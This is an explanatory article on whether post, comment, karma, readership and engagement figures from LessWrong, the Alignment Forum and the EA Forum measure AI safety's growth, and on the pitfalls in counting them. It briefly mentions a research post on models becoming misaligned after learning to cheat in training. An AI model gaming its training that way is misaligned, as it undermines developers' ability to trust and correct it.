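# LessWrong, Alignment Forum and EA Forum activity as a measure of AI safety's growth

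## The three forums and what their counts might measure

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Its technical core, AI alignment, concerns how to build systems that pursue the goals their developers intended. Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on this, and many of them have long published their ideas on websites before, or instead of, submitting them to a journal. People who want to know when and how fast the field grew therefore often turn to three linked discussion sites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). All three keep dated records of user activity. An activity count is a tally of posts, comments, votes, authors or visits over some period. It becomes an indicator when someone uses it to stand for the size of the field, and then it matters a great deal why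 the count changed.

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality, the skill of forming true beliefs and acting well on them. He seeded it with his essays from an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had turned to teaching rationality because he thought AI safety research needed people who were good at it.

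The same history puts the site's busiest years at 2011 to 2013. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. Some turned to the growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, some left for their own blogs, and Yudkowsky could concentrate on AI research because MIRI now had enough supporters. His departure is a problem for using the site's activity to measure AI safety, because the site lost its most important author to work in the field itself.

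By 2016, activity on LessWrong had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, according to a funding appeal on the grants website Manifund by Oliver Habryka, who led the site's later revival. Habryka dates the peak to 2015, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team, used the site's internal records and found that most measures peaked around 2011, then held steady or declined slowly until 2015. The earlier date looks right, and 2015 is probably when the slow decline became a collapse. Either way, 2016 is a misleading starting point for a growth chart, since a good part of any rise from there is recovery.

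Habryka's team rebuilt the site and opened the new version to the public in September 2017. Bloom (2019) notes in *A Brief History of LessWrong* that this was the first time LessWrong had full-time developers; volunteers had maintained it until then. The team replaced the old software, a modified copy of Reddit's, with its own, so any long-run count includes a break in the data. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong today.

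The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. It opened in 2014 with material from a group blog that ran from 2012 to 2014, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs it. People post there about AI safety, but also about global health, animal welfare and disagreements over the movement itself, so total activity can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

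In November 2018 CEA relaunched the EA Forum on LessWrong's new software, Forum Magnum. For years the two sites ran the same code with different settings and development teams, but their code is now separating. LessWrong converted its code to a new framework in 2025, and Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that CEA had begun moving the EA Forum to its own codebase, page by page. CEA expected the move to take another 12 to 18 months.

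### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum grew out of a smaller site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI publicly launched on 18 March 2015 to discuss the mathematical problems on its research agenda. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about similar topics on LessWrong. MIRI wanted a narrower site because academics it had sent to LessWrong wondered why decision theory appeared alongside polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Patrick LaVictoire's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), ruled out general advances in machine learning, existential risks, effective altruism and human rationality unless a contributor applied them directly to the forum's own problems. MIRI was already counting forum posts as research output before the Alignment Forum existed, and listed the number of posts, next to the number of papers,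 among the measures of its own success.

On 10 July 2018, Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, announced a closed test of a successor to the old site in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (Arnold 2018). He wrote that the old site was awkward to maintain, made it hard to bring in new researchers, and served one school of thought about alignment when researchers from different schools needed to talk to each other. He described a need for a "semi-private forum" where specialists could hold a focused technical discussion while everyone else could still read it and comment on LessWrong. One LessWrong user complained in the comments about "explicit status stratification".

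The full launch followed on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, called it a hub for technical alignment research and put the emphasis on newcomers, who would get better introductory material and an easier way into the discussion. The founders had considered what a field normally does at this stage, which is to start a journal or a conference, and judged that a website with immediate publication and ratings by fellow researchers would serve better. They hoped it would become "the archive and library of the field". (Alignment researchers have since begun to set up a journal after all; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is among the first advisers to *An Alignment Journal*.)

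At launch, the team imported everything from the Agent Foundations Forum, so a chart of posts by date begins before the site existed. Over the following weeks, the team also released about one post a day from three prepared series, which is part of why the first months look busy.

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but few can post there freely. The operators' August 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, the same range as at the launch, and said the group would not grow quickly. The operators usually wait to admit someone until several existing members are excited about the person's work, even if that person does alignment research for a living. The forum's own site gives the same rules under *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Because the operators deliberately limit membership, the number of members cannot track the number of researchers.

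Non-members get their posts onto the Alignment Forum through LessWrong. If a member or an administrator of the Alignment Forum thinks a LessWrong post belongs there, they can promote it. The post then appears on both sites, and its author can join the discussion of it on the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts to the Alignment Forum directly. A submitted post appears on LessWrong immediately and enters a review queue. Reviewers aim to decide within three days, partly based on how members respond to the post on LessWrong. If they reject it, they give the author at least a sentence of explanation.

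Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, because the two sites share one database and one set of accounts. The Alignment Forum is best thought of as a filtered view of LessWrong. The number of posts that reach the Alignment Forum depends on how much people write and on how diligently a few dozen members promote what they read.

### What there is to count

A post is a titled piece of writing with its own page, ranging from a two-line question to a research paper. Comments are the replies beneath it. A quick take is a short, informal note that isn't a full post. On the EA Forum, quick takes don't appear in the main list of posts, so a count based on that list excludes them.

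Karma is the score of a post, comment or user, and it comes from votes of unequal weight. For example, a post with one ordinary upvote, three strong upvotes worth two points each and one ordinary downvote has 6 karma from five votes. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and users with more karma cast heavier votes, as Bloom's *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) explains. Total karma can therefore rise faster as regular users gain karma, even if no more people are voting. Posts on the Alignment Forum also have a second score, marked with an omega, that reflects only the votes of users with voting rights there.

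Tags are topic labels, such as "AI", that authors, readers and moderators attach to posts. Analysts use them to work out what share of a site's posts concerns AI. The EA Forum introduced tags in June 2020, so topic shares for earlier years depend on labels people added later.

LessWrong also sorts posts into two classes. Moderators give frontpage status to posts that are broadly relevant to the site's interests and "timeless, i.e. not about recent events". The rest remain personal blogposts, which the homepage hides by default. A count of frontpage posts alone will therefore leave out much of what people write about the news, and two analysts who both report "posts on LessWrong" may be counting different sets of posts.

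A cross-post is one text that appears on two or more sites. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. Authors choose whether to cross-post between LessWrong and the EA Forum, since those two sites have separate databases, as a reply under *What's changing with the new Forum* pointed out in 2018. Each copy gathers its own comments. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one month LessWrong has 500 posts, the Alignment Forum 60 and the EA Forum 300, and that 40 texts appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The three totals add up to 860, but there are only 760 distinct texts (500 + 300 − 40), because the 500 LessWrong posts already include all 60 from the Alignment Forum.

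### Research, enthusiasm or news

If the number of AI posts on these sites doubles within a year, researchers may be doing more work and writing it up, more people may have become interested in the subject, whether or not they do research, or a news event may have prompted more discussion. The post count would rise in all three cases, but other measures should differ.

If research is behind the rise, the rise should last, because a researcher who joins the field this year will usually keep writing next year. It should also appear in records the forums don't produce, such as papers and staff numbers. Persistence alone is weak evidence, since a site can keep a larger audience for years without any more research being done. Research posts can also arrive in bursts. On 10 July 2018, the day the Alignment Forum's beta opened, a user asked why there were suddenly so many posts. Participants in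 a MIRI summer programme had spent the day writing up ideas they had been thinking about. The same exercise had yielded about two posts the year before. A daily chart would show a sharp spike that day, though no news had prompted it and the number of researchers in the field had presumably not changed.

Enthusiasm should show first in new accounts and votes, since signing up for LessWrong takes less than thirty seconds and voting takes one click. In the 2019 analysis, Bloom looked for this by grouping logged-in users by the time since they had first voted, commented, posted or viewed a page. After the relaunch, more newcomers were voting each month than at any earlier time in the site's history, but the number of new commenters was down. A site's audience can therefore grow without much growth in discussion. Bloom acknowledged that many old users had opened new accounts on the new site and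 were wrongly counted as newcomers.

Reaction to news should come in bursts that fade, with comments concentrated on a few posts about one event. The EA Forum has had such bursts. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, written after stepping down from running the site, Sarah Cheng (2026) says that drama drove engagement most strongly and also produced the worst comment sections. Cheng also describes a decline after the "FTX bump", named for the crypto exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors before it collapsed in November 2022. Activity of this kind is a very poor measure of how many people work on AI safety.

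Real episodes tend to mix the three. From April 2022, the number of AI posts on LessWrong rose sharply while other topics stayed roughly level. Yudkowsky had just published a despairing essay about the prospects for alignment, Google and OpenAI had presented striking new models, PaLM and DALL-E 2, and around the same time new training programmes had begun to bring people into full-time safety work. A monthly total for that spring doesn't separate frightened readers from new researchers, and some of those readers may have become researchers later. Where that happens, the count falls only part of the way back to its earlier level, and the lasting increase is the part worth checking against papers and headcounts.

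## Posts, comments and authors counted from the public record

LessWrong and the EA Forum both let outsiders download their public records, so anyone who can write a short program can chart posts per month. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count, and two careful people can choose differently and get different charts of the same site's activity.

### Building a monthly series

Both sites have offered a GraphQL interface. GraphQL is a query language in which a program specifies the kind of record to return, such as posts or comments, and the fields to include. Issa Rice (2018), in *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum*, explained the interface for people who found it intimidating. To count posts, a program needs little more than each post's identifier, author and date, though the karma score and number of comments are also useful. It requests and saves the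 posts from one date range at a time until it reaches the present. Then it removes duplicates, groups the posts by month and counts them.

The program has to fetch records one date range at a time because the sites limit what a single request can return. The code the sites share has rejected requests that skip past more than 2,000 records, since those slow the server down. An EA Forum analyst who writes as JWS avoided this by requesting four months at a time, up to 3,000 posts per request. That limit was ample for the EA Forum, but LessWrong had 749 posts in November 2025, or 2,996 over four months at that pace. In a slightly busier period, the same program would reach its limit without warning, and the chart would go flat while the site was growing. LessWrong's newer reading interface for AI agents returns at most 100 items per list, which is about four days of posts at the November 2025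 rate.

Filters are a less visible problem. Rice explains that outsiders can't write their own and can only choose a "view", a ready-made filter and sort order in the site's code. If they choose none, the site applies a default. Any count therefore depends on what a developer thought a listing should contain. Choosing settings also involves guesswork. In Rice's own sample query, a comment beside one setting reads "this seems to get both meta and non-meta posts".

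JWS could get only the date displayed on each post, which isn't always the date it was published. One EA Forum post was dated 1972.

The public record excludes drafts and deleted posts, so a count covers only what is public on the day it is taken. For example, a count of 2023's posts taken in May 2024 omits any that authors had deleted by then. Authors have had longer to delete older posts, which probably makes growth look a little steeper than it was.

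Spam and rejected submissions can inflate a count. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* lists comments removed by Akismet, an automatic spam filter, along with rejected posts and users whose posting the moderators have limited. According to LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section*, a team member reviews each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Rejected pieces stay in the database, and a user who asked for copies was told to fetch them through GraphQL. A count can also include them by accident. Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks software tests, logged a May 2026 code change whose notes list six queries that had been returning rejected comments to public parts of the site.

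Counting only posts above some karma score can filter out junk, but the weight of a vote has changed over the years. A post that scored 10 in 2012 didn't necessarily please the same number of people as one that scored 10 in 2025.

Counting accounts can overstate the number of people posting, because one person may have several. One man pointed out that he appeared twice in a 2018 ranking of LessWrong's most prolific authors, as Casebash and as Chris Leong. Counting only one author per post can understate the number. JWS's first analysis of the EA Forum recorded only the first-listed author, so a post by six researchers would add at most one person to the count.

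### Counting the same text twice

Totals for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum should never be added together, because posts that appear on both sites would be counted twice. *Kaj's shortform feed* (Kaj Sotala, 2018), for example, has the same identifier in its address on both sites, but separate scores of 6 on LessWrong and 2 on the Alignment Forum. A program that downloads a list from each site and adds them up without comparing identifiers will count this page as two posts.

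This error can also distort growth figures. Every post that a member promotes to the Alignment Forum counts twice, so the combined total would rise if members promoted more posts, even if nobody wrote anything new. The two copies of a cross-post between LessWrong and the EA Forum have different identifiers, so the analyst has to match them by title, author and date, and will miss some whose titles changed.

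Sotala's page is also a container for quick takes. It counts as one post, dated 31 March 2018, with 176 comments. Some of those comments are short essays that Sotala thought didn't deserve a post, and the rest are replies. Counting posts misses all of these comments, and dating comments by their post would put them all in March 2018, regardless of when people wrote them.

### Two pictures of LessWrong in 2018

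In 2018 Said Achmiz published graphs of LessWrong's whole history, including posts per month and comments per post, and shared the data behind them. Achmiz was the front-end developer of GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong. The LessWrong team replied that it thought the curve of posts over time roughly matched the one in its own graphs, but it was confused that the two looked somewhat different.

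The team suggested a few reasons for the difference. It had filtered out posts marked as spam, although it also said that such posts shouldn't have reached GreaterWrong. Achmiz's data included some posts from 2008, before LessWrong opened. The team also believed that Achmiz had grouped posts by week, while it had grouped them by month, although the published chart is headed "Posts per month". Weekly grouping would make the series more jagged and its values about a quarter as high, but the total number of posts would be the same and the long-run shape should be too. Achmiz later corrected some minor abnormalities caused by a problem in retrieving the data, which may also have contributed to the difference.

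So two groups with good access to the same database, one of them its owner, got different curves and couldn't say exactly why. Both curves are good enough to show the site's rise and decline over a decade, but neither would justify much confidence in a 10% change between consecutive months, especially since a 31-day month is 11% longer than February.

### Posts or comments per post

Users argued about which number in the graphs shows whether a forum is healthy. One thought posts per day stayed stable because people wanted attention, and that comments per post, which were slowly declining, were the more genuine indicator. Another missed the days when LessWrong received hundreds of comments a day, so many that this user had written a program to keep up with them.

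The site team disagreed about the trend. It thought the median number of comments per post had risen a little since the 2017 relaunch, while the average had probably stayed about the same. It attributed the once-high average mostly to Scott Alexander, whose posts drew enormous discussions before he moved to his own blog.

A single heavily discussed post can distort the average number of comments per post. Suppose five posts get 2, 4, 5, 6 and 183 comments. The average is 40 and the median is 5. If the author of the last post leaves, the average drops to about 4, while the median drops only to 4.5. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that conversation on the site had collapsed, even though the other four authors are getting as many comments as before.

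Comments per post can show changes that a count of posts misses. On the EA Forum, a contributor on global health found that the topic's share of posts stayed at about one in twenty for some three years after December 2022, while comments per post on the topic fell from more than six to about two. But the ratio is flawed because it also falls whenever people write more posts for the same readers.

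Comments per post looks like a worse measure of AI safety's growth than either side of the 2018 argument assumed. The user who missed the old days was puzzled that posts on AI alignment got so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory, although many more people must have been working on alignment by then. If that impression was right, comments per post fell while the field grew. One likely reason is that technical work is hard to comment on. In GreaterWrong's (2025) listing of LessWrong's leading posts for November 2025, a research post on how misaligned behaviour emerges when models learn to cheat in training has 260 points and 32 comments, while an essay about eating bear fat with honey and salt flakes has 334 points and 53 comments.

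### The EA Forum in 2023

JWS downloaded every surviving EA Forum post from September 2014 to June 2023. Activity was flat until the end of 2018, grew faster and faster until late 2022, and then fell somewhat. Posts peaked in August 2022 and comments in November. In most recent months, around a third of those who posted had never posted before, so the growth didn't come only from regulars writing more.

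*EA EDA* (2024), JWS's second study, covered only 2023 and included comments. JWS collected the data on 6 May 2024, averaged each day's numbers over the preceding 21 days, and scaled both series to start at 1.0. Posts and comments both declined over the year. Comments fell quickly in the first months, as the arguments over FTX's collapse died down, and levelled off around May, with occasional spurts later. JWS warns that January and February were very unusual months, which makes them a poor baseline.

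The line for posts was usually above the line for comments, even though JWS reported almost seven comments for every post, because each line shows change relative to its own starting point. For example, if posts fell from 10 a day to 8 and comments from 100 to 50, the line for posts would end at 0.8 and the line for comments at 0.5, though there would still be about six comments for every post.

JWS counted only comments on posts from 2023, so the count leaves out comments made in January on posts from the previous December. Much of the discussion in early January would have been on those posts, so the comment line probably starts too low, and the true fall was somewhat steeper than the graph suggests. The count also leaves out quick takes whose container page dates from an earlier year.

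AI safety became the most frequent topic tag on new posts in March 2023 and stayed so for the rest of the year. JWS attributed this to the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Over the whole year, AI safety ranked first by number of posts but third by number of comments and by total karma on posts, behind "Community" and "Building effective altruism" both times.

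This may not reflect growth in AI safety writing, because a topic can take a larger share of a shrinking forum without anyone writing more about it. For example, if AI safety went from 20% of 500 posts to 25% of 400, there would be 100 AI safety posts both times. (These figures are invented, since JWS's topic chart gives shares, not totals.) Tagging habits also changed. The average post had 1.6 tags in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023, and more tags per post make most topics seem more common. This matters less within a single year. AI safety did overtake the other topics in 2023, but the study doesn't establish whether people wrote more about it, or how much more.

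### A few people write much of it

JWS found participation so unequal that posts and comments per user were readable only on a logarithmic scale, and suggested a power law as a first approximation. Under a power law, the number of users at a given level of activity falls by the same factor each time that level doubles.

Suppose that 1,000 people post at least once in a year, 100 post at least ten times, 10 post at least a hundred times, and one posts a thousand times, with a smooth decline in between. They write about 7,500 posts in total, of which the ten busiest write about 3,300. If these ten leave, the number of posts falls by 44% and the number of authors by 1%. If instead 100 newcomers write one post each, the number of authors rises by 10% and the number of posts by just over 1%. These figures are again invented, and JWS didn't publish an exponent for the EA Forum. Total posts mostly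 reflect what a small group of heavy users did that year. Measuring whether a community grew therefore also requires a count of distinct authors, despite the faults of author counts.

Some of the most active accounts belong to organisations or bots. EA Japan published the most EA Forum posts in 2023. EA Italy came third, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety were also in the top ten. Posts in Japanese had the lowest average karma of any common topic, followed by translations, so a group that publishes translations in bulk can raise the number of posts without much effect on the discussion. SummaryBot, which posts automatic summaries, was the account whose commenting shifted most towards the second half of 2023. It added to the comment total while people were commenting much less than at the start of the year.

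The pattern persisted in 2024 and 2025. Matt Brooks, working with two colleagues, collected the EA Forum's posts and comments from those years and found that one user had written 1,134 comments, apparently more than SummaryBot. Brooks also ranked authors by the attention they drew, using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the post's author, and links from people who themselves attracted attention counted for more. The top author was CEA's content strategist, whose job is to make the forum a good place for discussion. Another user, the one with the 1,134 comments, scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place.

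### November 2025 on LessWrong

Inkhaven, a residency that Lightcone ran at its Berkeley campus in November 2025, is the clearest case of a few people changing a total. Forty-one writers paid to attend, and each had to publish a blog post every day. Lightcone counted 748 LessWrong posts that month and attributed about 212 of them to Inkhaven authors. (Its account misprints the year as 2026.) It also gave the average karma for each group, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

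| Posts in November 2025 | Number | Share of posts | Average karma | Total karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Inkhaven authors | 212 | 28% | 50 | 10,600 |
| By everyone else | 536 | 72% | 27.8 | about 14,900 |
| All | 748 | 100% | 34.1 | about 25,500 |

*Metric haven: quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* reports that posts rose 57%, from 477, presumably in October, to 749, and that words rose from 1.0 million to 1.46 million. The increase came from 21 people with an official role at Inkhaven and three outsiders who decided to join in. Members of the LessWrong team wrote 21% of the Inkhaven words on the site.

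Without the 212 posts, 536 remain, 12% more than the earlier 477. That difference of 59 posts may not be growth, since three imitators writing daily could produce up to 90. The comparison could also understate growth, because some of the people at Inkhaven must also have written some of the earlier 477 posts, and their posts are excluded from only one of the two months. A fair test would exclude the same people from both months. Without it, the figures don't show whether posting on the rest of the site grew, shrank or stayed level.

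Some of the new posts may have replaced quick takes. One regular reader felt that most of the interesting discussion was in quick takes in September and had moved back into posts by November. That shift would raise the number of posts by more than it raised the total amount of writing. The count also missed most of the writing from Inkhaven, because most residents published on Substack.

Inkhaven authors wrote 28% of the posts and earned 42% of the karma, so the extra posts are hard to dismiss as padding. They also wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts, making an Inkhaven post about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20 (11 of 212 against 9 of 536). Part of that advantage must come from who they were, since the group included LessWrong staff and other writers with an established audience. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13, possibly because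 readers had more to get through. A chart of posts with at least 15 karma would include more than half of the other writers' posts in the earlier month but less than half in November, so that threshold could make a modest rise in their output look like a fall.

In November 2025, about two dozen people set out to write every day on whatever they liked, and LessWrong's monthly total of posts rose by more than half. This increase has little to do with the size of AI safety. One reader, commenting on the figures afterwards, was "extremely glad" that the daily volume had gone back down. A long-run chart should include a note beside that month or show the number of authors next to the number of posts.

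Nobody appears to have published monthly 2026 totals for any of the three sites. Anyone compiling them will need to be stricter about rejected posts than earlier analysts were. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) ran samples of LessWrong posts through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which flagged 74% of the 2026 submissions from new users and 6% of those from established ones. A raw count of submissions would therefore largely track the output of language models. The EA Forum may soon have a break in its post counts too. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng argues for copying LessWrong's system of rejecting submissions and listing them separately, and expects that fewer people would post in the short term if CEA did so.

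## Readership and engagement figures from the site operators

Most people who read these forums never write on them, so they don't appear in the public record. Only the operators can see how many people visit, how often they return and how long they stay. Lightcone and CEA have released some of these figures, mostly in fundraising appeals and progress updates. CEA also built a public dashboard. In early 2026 a reader pointed out that it had no data after February 2025, and CEA replied that other projects had taken priority.

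### Visitors, users and hours

Unique visitor figures count browsers, not people. Google Analytics, a widely used tool for measuring web traffic, stores an identifier in the browser and uses it to detect repeat visits. Someone who reads LessWrong on a phone and a laptop normally counts as two visitors, and may count as a third after clearing the browser's stored data. Figures for logged-in users count accounts, which match people more closely but leave out everyone who reads without signing in.

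CEA counts someone as a monthly active user if they viewed at least one page of the EA Forum while logged in during the month. One user described opening the front page automatically to procrastinate, seeing nothing new and closing it again. A single logged-in visit like that would be enough to count as active for the month.

Engagement hours are meant to measure attention. CEA's code checks whether the page is visible, then uses mouse movements, key presses and scrolling to detect whether anyone is still there. Google's *User engagement* defines engagement more loosely, as the time someone spends with the page in focus. Under that definition, time could still be counted after the reader has walked away, whereas CEA's code would stop counting, so hours from the two systems aren't comparable. CEA's total also includes time on event listings, local group pages and other pages that aren't posts.

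Estimates of LessWrong's audience can differ at least a hundredfold depending on how a user is defined. In a late 2024 appeal, Lightcone put the audience at around 3 million unique users a year, but estimated that the site had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by the usual standards of other websites.

### LessWrong's readers and its automated visitors

Also in late 2024, a user asked how many people read LessWrong without posting. According to the reply, a typical week brought about 40,000 logged-out visitors, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters, who wrote 1,000 to 2,000 comments.

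These weekly figures are hard to reconcile with the yearly one. Many visitors come back, but even if none did, 44,000 a week would add up to only about 2.3 million a year, less than Lightcone's yearly figure of 3 million. A few weeks with very popular posts could explain some of the gap, or the two figures may come from systems that count visitors differently. Either way, a weekly figure from one year and a yearly figure from another can't be combined into a growth rate.

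Lightcone reported 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views for 2025, and called it the site's biggest year yet for traffic and engagement. Google Analytics showed almost twice as many users as in previous years, and around 65% more sessions and page views. But Lightcone warned in a footnote that AI agents had made Google Analytics much less reliable for measuring traffic, and that these numbers probably overstated the increase by about a factor of two. Halving the increases would leave a rise of about a third in page views and a little under half in users.

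The baseline is uncertain too. A 65% rise to 22 million page views implies about 13 million the year before, but Lightcone had given a figure of around 20 million a year in its previous appeal. From that figure, page views rose by only 10%, even with the agents included. Lightcone didn't explain the difference, which is too large to be due to the 2025 total being a few weeks short of a full year. LessWrong's readership probably grew in 2025, since Lightcone says other measures of activity also rose, but the page-view figures are compatible with anything from almost no growth to a rise of about a third.

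AI agents are harder to filter out of readership figures than earlier automated visitors. A simple crawler downloads the text of a page and usually doesn't run the analytics script, so it adds little to the figures. An agent can use an ordinary browser to click links and load whole pages, so its visit can look like a person's.

Wikipedia had a similar problem in May 2025, when the foundation that runs it noticed unusually high traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to be human. The foundation updated its bot detection and found that human page views over the following months were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024 (FlowingData, 2025). It could reclassify its traffic and publish a corrected trend, whereas Lightcone's factor of two is a rough estimate that a proper recount might raise or lower.

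Some of the growth that AI brought to LessWrong is real people. Lightcone says that language models seem to send hundreds to thousands of visitors to the site every day by recommending it as one of the best places to talk about AI. These visitors may well be interested in AI, but their number also depends on how many people use chatbots and which sites the chatbots recommend. Wikipedia's staff believe that generative AI has reduced visits to their site, because people get their answers without going there.

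Forum traffic figures can also miss a surge of public interest, because they exclude visits to other websites. In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures team, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, on a website that Lightcone helped to build. That website had about 5 million unique users in 2025, more than LessWrong, though they viewed only about two pages each, compared with five on LessWrong. Visitors spent about 745,000 hours on it that year. The last yearly total that Lightcone gave for LessWrong, in 2024, was 12 million minutes, or 200,000 hours. People therefore probably spent more time in 2025 on this one piece of writing about AI risk than on the whole of LessWrong.

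### The EA Forum's rise and fall

CEA has published more than Lightcone about how much time people spend on their sites. CEA (2021) reported in *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* that engagement hours had risen by 100.2% in the year to 1 October 2021. In response to a comment, it added that the forum had 727 monthly active users in October 2019, 1,140 in October 2020 and 1,954 in October 2021.

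In 2021, the number of EA Forum users grew by 71% (1,954 ÷ 1,140 = 1.71), while total time spent on the site grew by 100%. Either figure is a correct measure of the forum's growth that year. If the two series cover roughly the same people, the average user spent about 17% more time on the site than the year before (2.00 ÷ 1.71 = 1.17). A count of users misses this increase because someone who reads for an hour every day and someone who visits once each count as one user.

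CEA didn't track hours before 2020. From other data, it estimated that they had grown by 90% in the previous year, and it gave the growth over both years as about 380%. That should be 280%, because hours had reached 380% of their starting level (1.9 × 2.0 = 3.8). Monthly active users grew by 169% over the same two years.

The EA Forum kept growing for another year or so. Cheng (2024), in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*, gives about 4,500 monthly and 13,700 yearly logged-in users for the twelve months to September 2023. Cheng, who took over the Forum in August 2024, found that its usage figures had fallen steadily since early 2023.

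The size of the fall, like the size of the rise, depends on the measure. CEA (2023) reported 133,041 engagement hours for the first half of 2023, or about 735 a day. Two years later, a commenter put the average for the preceding six months at around 240 a day. If the two figures cover the same pages, engagement fell by two thirds. If the later figure covers only posts, not event listings or other pages, the comparable figure for 2023 is about 555 a day, and the fall is still more than half. The number of people who logged in at least once a year fell by only about 17%.

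| EA Forum measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 1,140 (October 2020) | 1,954 (October 2021) | +71% |
| Engagement hours | year to October 2020 | year to October 2021 | +100% |
| Engagement hours per day | about 735 (first half of 2023) | about 240 (six months to June 2025) | −67% |
| People who logged in during the year | about 13,700 (to September 2023) | 11,318 (2024) | −17% |
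| People who logged in during the year | 11,318 (2024) | 11,419 (2025) | +1% |
| People who read 20 or more posts and also wrote something | 1,809 (2024) | 1,798 (2025) | −1% |

Early 2023 is a high starting point here, as it is for posts and comments. But the gap between hours and users also has a simpler cause. A daily reader who starts opening the Forum only once a month still counts as a monthly active user, while their hours drop to almost nothing. A reader who studied CEA's dashboard in 2023 had already found that hours were back to roughly their April 2022 level, while the number of monthly users had fallen less. Hours therefore show a loss of interest earlier than monthly users do.

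### Fewer staff and steady use

EA Forum usage stopped falling in October 2024. Cheng (2025) reports in *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* that many of the site's measures had been stable since then, and in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* that they were still stable. The yearly totals for 2024 and 2025 are almost identical.

Meanwhile, CEA was cutting the Forum's staff. *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* (Cheng, 2024) reports that the team running the Forum had as many as ten people in early 2023 and that its budget peaked at about $2 million a year. By October 2024 the team had six people and a budget of about $1.6 million, and it spent about a fifth of its time on other projects. In spring 2025 the Forum itself took up the equivalent of about 3 full-time staff. By June 2025 this had fallen to 2.5, at a cost of about $600,000 a year, and in 2026 it was a little over 1.5.

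The site lost users fastest when it had the most staff, and held steady as they left. Even so, the staff seem to have made a difference. A LessWrong developer pointed out in the debate over costs that the EA Forum had about eight times as many active users as a few years before, and argued that software development was a large part of the reason. The older versions of both sites, which had little or no paid development, got perhaps a fifth of the use, and LessWrong nearly died. But the staff's work evidently doesn't control the figures from one year to the next. Cheng was surprised by how little the technical work seemed to help while engagement was falling, including changes that had looked certain to work.

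The EA Forum also barely grew in 2025, while CEA's other programmes grew quickly. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, made growing the effective altruism community a shared goal and kept the Forum as one of CEA's main programmes. CEA sorts the people it reaches into tiers, from those curious about effective altruism to those already working on its causes, and each tier grew by 20 to 25% in 2025. CEA counted 28% more people at its EA Global conferences and more than twice as many at its virtual events, but only 1% more people logging in to the Forum. Forum logins therefore reflected little of the movement's growth that year, although part of the difference is that CEA can raise attendance by running more events.

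CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* set a target for 2026 of at least 10 to 15% growth in each tier. This was above CEA's 2025 target of 7.5 to 10%, but deliberately below the growth it had achieved. The Forum's team stopped pursuing growth that year. Cheng had come to think growth was the wrong goal for the site, and preferred a smaller, healthier community to a larger one that was more like the rest of the internet.

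### Engagement as a target

The 100.2% rise in 2021 met CEA's own target of 100%. This makes the figure harder to use as evidence of outside interest, because a number that people are trying to raise partly measures their effort (Goodhart's law). In the quarter before it announced the result, CEA cross-posted hundreds of older articles from other organisations, helped a popular blogger republish a series of posts, and launched a creative writing contest. These were reasonable ways to serve the forum's readers, but some of them would have raised engagement even if no more people cared about the subject.

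A new feature can have the same effect. CEA added AI-narrated audio to posts, which Cheng very approximately estimates brings in 8 hours of engagement a day, about 3% of the daily total of 240 hours in early 2025. Cheng's best post had collected about 23 hours in total, which the audio feature matches in about three days.

By default, LessWrong tells users about new karma once a day, so that they won't keep coming back to check. The EA Forum did the same until early 2025, when CEA made these notifications immediate. One user objected that on sites such as Twitter and Reddit, "engagement" often looks like addiction. Cheng conceded that the change moved the Forum in that direction, but thought it was within reason because former users had said they forgot the site existed. The decline had stopped before the change, so the new notifications can't have stopped it, but they may have helped to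 keep the figures level afterwards.

The larger problem is that much of the engagement is with effective altruism's discussion of itself. In the first half of 2023, readers spent 39,965 hours on posts in the "Community" category, which covers the movement's own affairs, and 60,507 hours on all other posts. Community posts therefore took about two fifths of the total. These figures fit Cheng's remark in 2026 that drama drove engagement most and produced the worst comment sections. A team that cared only about total hours would have had good reason to encourage more Community posts.

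Growth can also drive away some of the people who made a forum worth reading. In *Brief thoughts on CEA's stewardship of the EA Forum*, Sempere (2023) complained that CEA was catering more and more to newcomers as the audience grew, and that the site was coming to resemble Reddit. Cheng replied that new users were some of the most valuable contributors and that making the site more accessible was generally good. Traffic totals can't settle this disagreement because they don't distinguish experienced researchers from curious newcomers.

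### Readers who never post

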